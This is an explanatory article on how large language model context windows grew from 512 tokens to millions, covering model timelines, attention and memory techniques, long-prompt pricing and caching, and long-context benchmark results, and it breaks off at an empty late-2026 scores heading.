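# Growth of maximum context window length in large language models

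## What is a context window, and how did it grow from 512 tokens to millions?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token at a time. Tokens are the units of text the model reads and writes, and on average each is about three quarters of an English word. Short, common words usually take one token, while longer or rarer words take several. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, usually counting input and output together.

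In 2018, the best-known language models had windows of 512 tokens, about a page of print. As of December 2026, the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have windows of about 1 million tokens, and a few models from other companies have windows of 4 or 10 million.

A model can draw information from only two places, its weights and its context window. Training stores general knowledge in the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anything specific to the task, such as a contract, a program or the instructions, has to be in the window to affect the answer. A model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so a chat application typically resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and a long conversation gradually fills the window. When space runs short, the application has to drop old messages or replace them with a summary. Developers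 call the summarising step compaction.

### What fits in a window

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to the model directory LLM Reference. The model's input and output share its context window. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. These two limits add up to the full window, so even the longest permitted prompt leaves room for the longest permitted output. The output includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates before its visible answer and which can take up much of the 128,000 on a hard problem.

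Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens and an output limit of the same size, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. Input, reasoning and output share that window, so a prompt of 900,000 tokens leaves about 149,000 for reasoning and output. The output can approach a million tokens only if the prompt is almost empty. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, limits output to 128,000 tokens however short the prompt is.

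A 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens, so a window of 1 million tokens holds eight such novels. The news item *MiniMax M3 Launches with 1M Token Context and Agentic Coding Focus* puts 1 million tokens at roughly 750,000 words. The testing company Artificial Analysis puts it at about 1,500 A4 pages in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

Code uses more tokens than its line count might suggest. The startup Mirendil equates 10 million tokens with about 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines (杨, 2026, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*). That is enough for a codebase the size of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models. At the same rate, a 1-million-token window holds about 50,000 lines, which is enough for a substantial application but only a small part of a web browser or an operating system.

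### The record from 2018 to 2026

The table gives advertised windows, the sizes that developers state for their models. A model's usable length, the input length up to which it stays above a stated accuracy on a stated task, can be far shorter. "K" means roughly a thousand, so GPT-4's 8K window is 8,192 tokens. In the last column, "on sale" means that customers could pay to use the model at that length, and "open" means that the developer published the weights for anyone to download.

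| Date | Model | Developer | Context window (tokens) | Status at that length |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 512 | Open |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 512 | Open |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1,024 | Open, in stages |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2,048 | Research paper, then on sale |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 4,096 | On sale |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 8K and 32K | On sale, limited access at first |
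| May 2023 | Claude | Anthropic | 100K | On sale |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 128K | On sale as a preview |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 200K | On sale |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 1M | Limited preview; research tests to 10M |
| June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 2M | On sale |
| August 2024 | LTM-2-mini | Magic | 100M | Research model |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1M | On sale |
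| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 10M | Open |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 1M | On sale |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 1M | Public beta |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 2M | On sale |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 400K | On sale |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 1M | On sale |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1.05M | On sale |
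| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1.05M | On sale |
| October 2026 | Fern 0.1 | Mirendil | 10M | Announced, not yet open to users |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.05M | On sale |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1M | On sale |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | Subquadratic | 4M | Developer console open |

### Slow doubling, then a jump in 2023

GPT-1 and BERT had context windows of 512 tokens, which was enough for most of the tasks researchers gave them, such as classifying a sentence or answering a question about a paragraph. Over the next four years, OpenAI doubled the window three times, to 1,024 tokens with GPT-2, 2,048 with GPT-3 and 4,096 with GPT-3.5. Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation, which was a major reason windows stayed this short.

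These limits made long documents hard to work with. A 20-page report of 10,000 words comes to about 13,000 tokens, so anyone who wanted GPT-3 to summarise it had to cut it into at least seven pieces, summarise each one and then summarise the summaries. This process could easily lose a connection between page 2 and page 19.

GPT-4 arrived in March 2023 with a standard window of 8K tokens and a larger version at 32K. Two months later Anthropic raised Claude's window to 100K, making it the first commercial model that could fit a whole novel of moderate length. In November OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with a 128K window, and about two weeks later Anthropic released Claude 2.1 with 200K. That was nearly 50 times as long as GPT-3.5's window at the start of the year.

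Most developers were well behind these two. The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of models with their windows and dates, and in it Meta's Llama 2 appears in July 2023 with 4K, one week after Anthropic's Claude 2 with 100K. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro still had 32K in February 2024. The rest caught up over the following months, and by the summer of 2024 a window of about 128K had become ordinary: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2, Qwen2 and DeepSeek-V2 all had one. (Epoch AI rounds the windows and dates each model by a particular released version. Its table is therefore a better guide to what was typical than to who was first, and Claude's 100K window of May 2023 doesn't appear in it until Claude 2 in July.)

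### The million-token phase

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 1 million tokens, five times that of Claude 2.1. At first only a limited group of testers had the full length, while the standard version offered 128K. By June Google had opened a 2-million-token window to developers generally. It had also reported research tests at up to 10 million tokens but did not offer that length for sale.

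The largest number in the table comes from Magic, a startup working on AI for programming. In August 2024 it described LTM-2-mini, a model with a window of 100 million tokens, which it said was equivalent to about 10 million lines of code. Magic's conversion assumes ten tokens per line and Mirendil's assumes twenty, so window sizes given in lines of code are hard to compare between companies. Magic presented LTM-2-mini as research and did not offer it to customers. Like Google's 10-million-token tests, it shows what a developer could build but doesn't count toward the record of what people could use.

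Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout in April 2025 with an advertised context window of 10 million tokens, the longest of any model available to the public. A year earlier, Meta's longest window was Llama 3's 8K tokens, so its advertised maximum had grown more than a thousandfold in twelve months. Anyone could download Scout, but running it at full length required users to supply enough memory.

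GPT-4.1 followed nine days after Scout and gave OpenAI a 1-million-token window. Anthropic was the last of the three leading laboratories to reach that length. After 21 months at 200K, it released a 1-million-token window in beta for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the window became generally available on 13 March 2026 with those two newer models.

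### Level at the leading laboratories

After that, the context windows of flagship models stopped growing. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. The windows of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are about 5% larger.

OpenAI's flagship context window shrank after GPT-4.1 before growing again. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* reports that the December 2025 model had a 400,000-token window, less than half of what GPT-4.1 had offered that April. By the summer of 2026, the window was back above 1 million tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a 1,050,000-token window, with up to 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, the same limits GPT-6 Astra would have in September.

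GPT-6.2 Astra, from 17 November, also left the limits unchanged. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists the same three limits as OpenAI's model page. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, a price comparison by MapleHill Labs (2026), lists the same context window of 1.05 million tokens for access through OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

Google has reduced its maximum context window. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 million tokens, and Epoch AI lists the same length for an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro went back to 1 million the next month, and Gemini 4 Argon still has that limit. This is fairly good evidence that the plateau is a choice, since a company that sold a 2-million-token window in 2024 could presumably sell one in 2026 if it thought the extra length was worth the cost.

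Some Grok models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, list a longer window of 2 million tokens, beginning with Grok 4 Fast in September 2025. Windows beyond that length come from startups, and it matters whether anyone can use them yet.

In late October 2026, Mirendil announced Fern 0.1, with a context window of up to 10 million tokens (Mirendil, 2026). This would match Llama 4 Scout's advertised maximum. The company describes the window as enough for days of work by an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by running commands and reacting to the results. At the announcement, developers could only apply for early access, and EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access as "coming soon" on 13 November.

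Subquadratic launched SubQ Savant on 2 December 2026 with a window of 4 million tokens and a link to a console for trying it (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026). Other models have had longer windows, but Subquadratic claims that Savant is the first to combine 4 million tokens with accurate retrieval, strong reasoning and fast responses. The company describes Savant's intelligence as "approaching the Sonnet class", which is Anthropic's middle tier. So a customer who needs several million tokens in one request can probably get them in December 2026, but not from a model as capable as the flagships.

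### Default and maximum windows

A model's maximum context window is the longest its developer allows through the API, but the application a person uses may offer much less. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the best-documented example.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but an update to the command-line version of Codex on 18 July capped its input at 272,000, about a quarter of that. Paying users filed complaints, and one called the change a "severe regression". In *The Context Window Gap*, Vaughan (2026) thought their frustration was fair but the engineering decision was sensible. Users could raise the cap themselves. In August an OpenAI engineer posted instructions, archived by the newsletter The Code, for setting the window to 1,000,000 tokens in a configuration file and starting compaction at around 900,000. The engineer added that OpenAI had "tuned the default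 carefully".

GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* places close to GPT-6 Astra in ability, kept the same default of 272,000 tokens. On 12 October 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced a new default of 500,000 in Codex and in Work, the company's application for office tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the change in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). The model and its maximum of 1 million tokens did not change, and users could still set a higher or lower value by hand.

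Sottiaux said OpenAI made the increase so that Codex would need compaction much less often, which helps on long tasks where early details still matter later. He also said that, after thorough testing, 500,000 tokens gave the best balance of experience and performance for the great majority of users, and that OpenAI would keep raising the limit. Cost may have influenced the old setting of 272,000 tokens, since OpenAI charges developers more per token for GPT-6 Astra when the input exceeds that length. With the new default, OpenAI dropped the long-context surcharge for GPT-6.1 Sol when counting usage against a subscription.

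## What made longer windows possible, and what does a long prompt cost?

In 2020, three limits kept context windows short. Computation grew with the square of the text's length, memory grew in proportion to it, and models could not represent positions later than those in their training texts. Researchers have since eased all three enough for million-token windows, but computation and memory still make long prompts expensive.

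### Comparing every pair of tokens

Attention is the operation by which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It multiplies a token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. This lets the word "it" pick up information from a noun several pages back. The model runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in sets called heads, and repeats them in every layer.

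The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,048,576 tokens is 512 times as long as one that fills GPT-3's 2,048-token window, so it has about 262,000 times as many pairs.

Attention accounts for little of the computation at short lengths. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, performs roughly 810 billion operations per token outside attention, however long the text is. Attention adds about 4 million operations per output token for every token already in the context, according to the formula in Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024). Attention is therefore about 1% of the computation at 2,048 tokens but more than 80% at 1 million.

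The straightforward method also stored a score for every pair of tokens. At 1,048,576 tokens, the table of scores holds about a trillion numbers and takes up 2.2 terabytes for one head in one layer. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the whole table. It loads one block of queries and one block of keys and values into the chip's small, fast memory, computes their scores, adds the result to a running total and discards the scores. The answer and the number of comparisons stay the same, but the memory needed grows in proportion to the length.

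Ring Attention, introduced by Hao Liu and colleagues in 2023, splits one text across many chips. While a chip works on one block of keys and values, it passes that block to the next chip in the ring and receives another. Once the blocks have gone around the ring, each chip has compared its own part of the text with the whole. Doubling the number of chips doubles the length of text they can hold, but doesn't reduce the total computation.

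Sparse attention reduces compute by skipping most of the comparisons between tokens. In the simplest version, each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance behind it. In Google's Gemma 3, five out of six layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, and the sixth attends to all earlier tokens. Other versions select tokens by content. DeepSeek's version runs a lightweight scoring step over all earlier tokens, then applies full attention to the highest scorers. The scoring step still covers every pair of tokens, so its compute grows quadratically with prompt length, although each comparison takes much less compute than in full attention.

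Subquadratic says its own method avoids this because the computation for both selection and attention grows only in proportion to prompt length. The company reports that each attention layer of SubQ Savant needs 23 times less computation than ordinary attention for a 128K-token prompt, and 575 times less for a 4-million-token prompt. It also reports that Savant produces its first output token after 10.28 seconds with a 1-million-token prompt and after 45 seconds with 4 million. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas a model that spent most of its time on quadratic attention would take nearly 16 times as long. The timings are consistent with the claim, but they are the developer's own, and the factor of 575 covers only the attention layers.

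### Memory for every token already read

To write each new token, the model needs the keys and values of everything before it. Recomputing them every time would be very wasteful, so it keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. The size per token, in bytes, is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for the model storing both a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and each number takes 2 bytes. That gives 516,096 bytes, or about 0.5 megabytes, per token, compared with about four bytes for the same token as plain text.

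At 1 million tokens, the cache reaches 516 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for running large models in 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache would fill about six and a half of them. The model's weights take another 810 gigabytes at the same precision. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's text needs its own cache. Magic did the same calculation for 100 million tokens and got 51 terabytes, which would take 638 H100s for a single user.

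These figures already include a large saving, because Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads for queries but only 8 for keys and values, so 16 query heads share each set. With a separate set for every head, as in GPT-3, the cache at 1 million tokens would exceed 8 terabytes. Noam Shazeer of Google proposed sharing one set across all heads in 2019, and other Google researchers published grouped-query attention, the compromise that Llama uses, in 2023.

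Even small models need a lot of memory for long prompts. In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released two open models with 1-million-token windows. According to Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, using the full window takes at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 7-billion-weight model and at least 320 for the 14-billion-weight model. Willison tried the smaller one with an 80,000-token window on a 64-gigabyte Mac that was already using much of its memory, and had to stop it before the machine crashed. Awni Hannun ran a compressed version with a 120,000-token prompt on a more powerful Mac. It took 350 seconds to process the prompt, then generated 31 tokens per second.

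Magic claimed a far larger saving for LTM-2-mini, its research model with a 100-million-token window. It said the model needed a small fraction of one H100's memory per user, and about 1,000 times less computation per output token than Llama 3.1 405B's attention would need at that length. Magic expected that factor to be 500 for its largest planned model. It did not explain in the announcement how the algorithm works, so outsiders cannot judge the trade-offs from the announcement alone.

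### Positions beyond the training length

Attention relies on a position encoding for information about where each token is in the sequence. GPT-1, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned theirs as a table with one entry per position. GPT-3's table had 2,048 entries, so it had none for position 2,049.

Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced rotary position encodings in 2021, and most open models now use them. The method groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair, like a clock hand, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs complete a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest in a typical early model take more than 50,000. When the model compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, the rotation affects the score only through the distance *m* − *n*.

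This gives every position a set of angles, however late it comes. But when a model is trained on 2,048 tokens, the slowest-changing angles cover only a small part of the circle, and the model's output breaks down when they go much further. In 2023, Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta found a simple remedy called position interpolation. To stretch a window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, they divided every position by 16, so that token 32,000 got the angles of position 2,000. The model then adapted within about a thousand further training steps.

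But this puts neighbouring tokens only a sixteenth of a step apart, which blurs the fast hands that help the model distinguish them. YaRN, published later that year by Bowen Peng and colleagues, leaves the fast hands unchanged, stretches the slow ones, and blends the two treatments for those in between. Qwen's 1-million-token models use Dual Chunk Attention, which splits the text into chunks and renumbers the distances between tokens so that they stay within the range the model was trained on. According to Willison, the Qwen team warned that accuracy may fall beyond 262,144 tokens in software without this technique.

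Stretching also reduced the compute needed for training. A developer can train mostly on short texts, where attention takes little compute, and finish with a much shorter stage on long ones.

### From GPT-4 32K to the long-context surcharge

According to Epoch AI, Google chose not to release its 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the high cost. This account is second-hand, but the memory required makes it plausible. Although Gemini's design isn't public, a cache with Llama 3.1 405B's proportions would take 5.2 terabytes at 10 million tokens, enough to fill the memory of about 65 H100s for one user.

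Developers charge separate rates for input and output tokens, usually quoted per million. OpenAI's *Language models*, a price list from April 2024, gives $60 for input and $120 for output on the 32K version of GPT-4, twice the rates of the standard version. The input price was the same in 2023, when Pike's *32K of Context in Your Pocket* put the cost of filling the window once at $1.92, compared with $0.24 for standard GPT-4. OpenAI then charged $10 for input on GPT-4 Turbo, so filling its 128K window cost about $1.28, less than filling GPT-4's 32K window.

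Million-token windows brought a long-context surcharge, a higher price per token once the input passes a threshold. In May 2024, Google charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 128,000 tokens and $7 beyond that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's input price rose from $1.25 to $2.50 above 200,000 tokens, and its output price rose from $10 to $15.

Anthropic adopted the same pattern in August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, raising its price from $3 to $6 for input and from $15 to $22.50 for output when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, the higher rates applied to the whole request, not just the tokens past the threshold. By March 2026 OpenAI also had a surcharge, starting at 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.4.

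Anthropic dropped its surcharge for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 13 March 2026. This cut the price of a 900,000-token prompt to Sonnet 4.6 from $5.40 to $2.70.

### The bill in December 2026

OpenAI has kept its surcharge for long prompts. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the full request. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises that to about $5.44. The longest permitted prompt, 922,000 tokens, costs $18.44, and the maximum output of 128,000 tokens would add $9.60.

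OpenAI applies the same proportional surcharge to its cheaper models, according to its price table. The input price for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest, rises from 10 to 20 cents per million tokens. A 922,000-token prompt to Luna costs about 18 cents, a hundredth of the price on Astra, so the choice of model affects the bill far more than the surcharge does.

Claude Fable 5.2 has no threshold, and Anthropic's *Pricing* confirms that the standard rate covers the full 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that rate as $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Anthropic still adds a surcharge for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, which costs five times as much per token once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, a steeper increase than OpenAI's.

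Google's Gemini 4 Neon probably has no long-context price threshold either. Google Cloud lists a single price of $3 for input and $15 for output, with no long-context column for any Gemini 4 model. A general footnote on the same page still mentions higher rates above 200,000 tokens, which do apply to the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, based on Google's separate price list for developers, also found no threshold.

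The table compares only standard input prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates come from TrustList, and Gemini 4 Argon's have applied since a promotion ended on 30 November.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Threshold | 272,000-token prompt | 922,000-token prompt |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | Doubles above 272,000 | $2.72 | $18.44 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | Doubles above 272,000 | $2.18 | $14.75 |
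| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | None | $2.18 | $7.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | None listed | $1.09 | $3.69 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | None listed | $0.82 | $2.77 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost the same up to 272,000 tokens, and beyond that Astra costs twice as much. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can have a different token count on each model. Filling Fable's window costs $8, about four times what it cost to fill GPT-4's 32K window in 2023, for roughly thirty times as much text.

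### Paying for the same text again

An agent resends its whole history with every step, so its user pays for the early tokens repeatedly. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the history reaches 500,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the agent has sent 25.25 million in total. On Claude Fable 5.2, that input would cost $202, excluding output charges.

Prompt caching avoids most of the computation needed to process a long prompt again. The provider keeps the key-value cache from one request and reuses it for the next, so the model has to process only the new text. This works only if the beginning of the prompt is unchanged, since each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If a word on page 1 changes, the model has to recompute everything that follows.

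On Fable, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs 20 cents per million, a fortieth of the ordinary price. If the cache doesn't expire during the run, the 100 steps cost $5.00 for storing new text and $4.95 for rereading old text, or about $10 in total instead of $202. On GPT-6 Astra, cached input costs $1 per million tokens before the surcharge, which doubles it, and caching cuts the cost of the same run from about $431 to $51.

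Caching was less attractive when Google introduced it for Gemini in May 2024. It halved the price of reused text but added a storage fee of $4.50 per million tokens per hour, as Willison noted at the time, so it saved money only on text that was reused often.

The other way to save money is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Without caching, summarising 500,000 tokens in 20,000 reduces the input cost of the next Fable request from $4 to 16 cents. With caching, compaction saves less than 10 cents per request, because rereading the full history costs only 10 cents. Writing the summary costs 80 cents in output, and reading the history once more and storing the summary add another 30 cents, so compaction takes about a dozen further requests to pay for itself.

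Compaction can also lose details that the agent needs later. Anthropic's announcement of the March 2026 price change quotes a customer describing long debugging sessions: "Then compaction kicks in. Details vanish." Another customer raised the window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. Anthropic chose these testimonials to promote its longer window, but the second result is plausible, since an agent that has lost a detail may have to search for it again.

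## How much of a long context can models use?

Accepting a long prompt is easier than using it well, as Mai and Attia noted in *HELM Long Context* (2025). Results depend heavily on the task. The easiest task is finding one out-of-place sentence, which the best models have done in prompts of 1 million tokens since early 2024. Following a whole novel is much harder, and most tests of that kind of understanding use well under a million tokens.

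### Finding one sentence

In the simplest needle test, the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. The programmer Greg Kamradt popularised the test in November 2023. He put a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park into a stack of essays by the investor Paul Graham, then asked GPT-4 Turbo for the best thing to do in San Francisco. The model's recall began to decline when the text reached about 73,000 tokens, a little over half its window. Three months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99% of needles, even in research tests at 10 million tokens.

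Near-perfect scores soon became common, but they are weak evidence of how well models handle other tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, points out that the question usually shares words with the needle. A model can find the sandwich sentence just by looking for "San Francisco", and a remark about sandwiches also stands out among essays on startups.

Low scores can also understate what a model can do. Claude 2.1 scored only 27% in Anthropic's version of the test. When Anthropic began the model's reply with a phrase about the most relevant sentence in the context, the score rose to 98%. The model could evidently find the sentence before this change, but tended not to base an answer on something that looked out of place.

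The position of information in the prompt used to matter a lot. In "Lost in the Middle" (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 short passages, only one of which held the answer, and varied that passage's position. GPT-3.5 answered about 76% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. It got 56% with no passages at all, so the passages didn't help when the answer was in the middle. The prompts were only about 4,000 tokens long.

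In 2025, Chroma hid a "needle", a short piece of text for models to find, at 11 positions in a long input and found no notable difference in performance between positions. Position probably matters less for simple retrieval than it once did, though Chroma's test had no set of competing passages like the one in the 2023 study.

### Several needles and several steps

RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, extends the needle test to 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. In the tracing task, one line of the text sets a variable to 12345, a much later line sets a second variable equal to the first, and so on. The model must list every variable with that value. In the aggregation tasks, it must find the most common words in the whole text.

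Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models, all with advertised windows of at least 32K tokens. Only about half still met the paper's modest standard at 32K, which was a score of about 86%, the same as the smallest Llama 2 model's score on texts of 4K tokens.

Mirendil's Fern 0.1 scored very differently on different tasks at its full 10 million tokens. It scored 100% on retrieving a single needle and 90% on multi-key retrieval, where the text contains many needles of the same form and the model must return the one with a given label. On multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from separate passages, it scored 45%. Multi-hop questions are harder in short texts too, so a fair measure of the effect of length would compare the 45% with Fern's score on the same questions in a short text. Outsiders can't yet check these scores because Fern isn't open to users.

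Subquadratic reports a RULER score of 92.6% for SubQ Savant at 4 million tokens, averaged over all 13 tasks. Eight of the 13 are needle tasks. If Savant got all eight right, it averaged about 81% on the other five. That would still be a strong result at this length, but the average can't show whether Savant scored poorly on one of the five.

### Similar passages and missing keywords

Real documents often contain near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract or several emails about the same meeting. Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell such passages apart. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user asks an assistant for many short pieces of writing. Some requests are identical. For example, the user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times and get eight different poems. At the end, the model must reproduce, say, the third one. Searching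 for "tapirs" turns up all eight, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

OpenAI's version has 2, 4 or 8 matching passages and scores the answer by how similar it is to the correct text. When OpenAI released the test in April 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 46% at 1 million tokens with only two matching passages, about what it would have scored by picking one of the two at random.

NoLiMa, published in 2025 by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, makes the needle harder to find by removing the words it shares with the question. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and make that connection among thousands of unrelated sentences. At 32K tokens, most of the models tested scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of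 the best, fell from 99% to 70%.

Chroma calculates that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-and-needle pairs depend on outside knowledge of this kind, so the benchmark tests knowledge as well as reading. But the models usually succeeded when the text was short, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the decline.

NoLiMa has remained difficult for some models. Ginsburg (2026), in *UNREAL*, added a small component to existing language models that selects relevant passages and removes distracting ones before the model answers. This raised accuracy on NoLiMa at 128K tokens from 1.0% to 24.83%. In the roughly three-quarters of answers that were still wrong, either the component removed the needle or the model failed to connect it to the question.

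Chroma's experiments separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. The researchers wrote needles that resembled the question to different degrees and changed only the amount of surrounding text. Models that answered correctly in short texts made more mistakes in long ones, and accuracy fell faster when the needle resembled the question less. Because the needle and question stayed the same, the added text must have caused the decline.

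They also planted distractors, sentences that nearly answer the question. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A confident wrong answer is worse for someone reviewing a contract, because nothing in it signals a problem.

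Chroma sells retrieval software, which shortens prompts by picking out relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts are unreliable. But the study's design is sound, and Chroma published the code so that others can repeat the tests. The study's age is a bigger limitation, since its newest models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, date from the first half of 2025.

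### Understanding a story

Fiction.LiveBench tests the kind of understanding that lets a reader notice a character is lying because of something revealed 200 pages earlier. It uses stories from Fiction.live, a site where writers share and discuss their work. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories. Answering them requires keeping events in order, working out what each character knows and inferring what the text only implies.

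The makers cut each story to several lengths, from little more than the essential details up to the original, and test the model on each version. The longest versions reach 192K tokens. Since the question stays the same, a drop in score at longer lengths is mostly due to the extra text. Epoch AI uses this benchmark and MRCR to estimate how fast usable context length has grown.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to score 100% at 128K tokens on one long-context benchmark, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 90.6%. Llama 4 did poorly, although its advertised window of up to 10 million tokens was 50 times as long as o3's 200,000. The Decoder judged it barely useful for anything beyond simple word searches.

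These percentages come from very few questions. A score of 90.6% is impossible with 36 questions but matches 29 correct answers out of 32, so four questions probably had no version at that length. If so, Gemini and o3 differed by only three questions. If we treat the 32 as a random sample, Gemini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%, and o3's could be as low as 89%. The benchmark is too small to rank two good models reliably, though it can show that Llama 4 was far behind. It also covers only fiction from a single site, and 192K tokens is less than a fifth of a flagship model's context window today.

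Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, tested seven models on novels, many longer than 128K tokens. Their benchmark, TLDM, has models summarise the plot, describe its world and report how much time has passed in the story. None of the models kept a stable understanding beyond 64K tokens.

This task is quite different from the one on which o3 got a perfect score at twice that length, which may explain the apparent contradiction. A question about one character may depend on a handful of scenes, whereas working out how much time passes in a novel requires tracking every phrase like "three weeks later" from the first chapter to the last. A model that misses a few of these phrases can still answer most questions about the plot. Hamilton and colleagues also released the first version of their paper in May 2025, so their result probably describes models from around that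 time.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more kinds of document, with 1,500 samples in English and Chinese from real news, law, medicine, literature, code and other sources. The samples span 25 kinds of task and six lengths from 8K to 256K tokens. Some tasks depend on one part of the text, such as finding a clause that breaks a given rule, while others depend on all of it, such as finding every contradiction.

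Chen and colleagues found that, across 46 models, usable length was typically shorter than the advertised window. Improving how a model handles long text raised scores more than making the model larger did. Reasoning step by step before answering also helped, but mainly in models trained to do so. Other models gained little from being told to think first, and some got worse.

Five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the questions and reference answers, which human experts then checked and corrected. In an audit of 300 samples, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct. The same five models also took the test, which may have favoured them slightly. This doesn't undermine the main finding, since most of the models showed a gap between advertised and usable length.

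### Scores in late 2026

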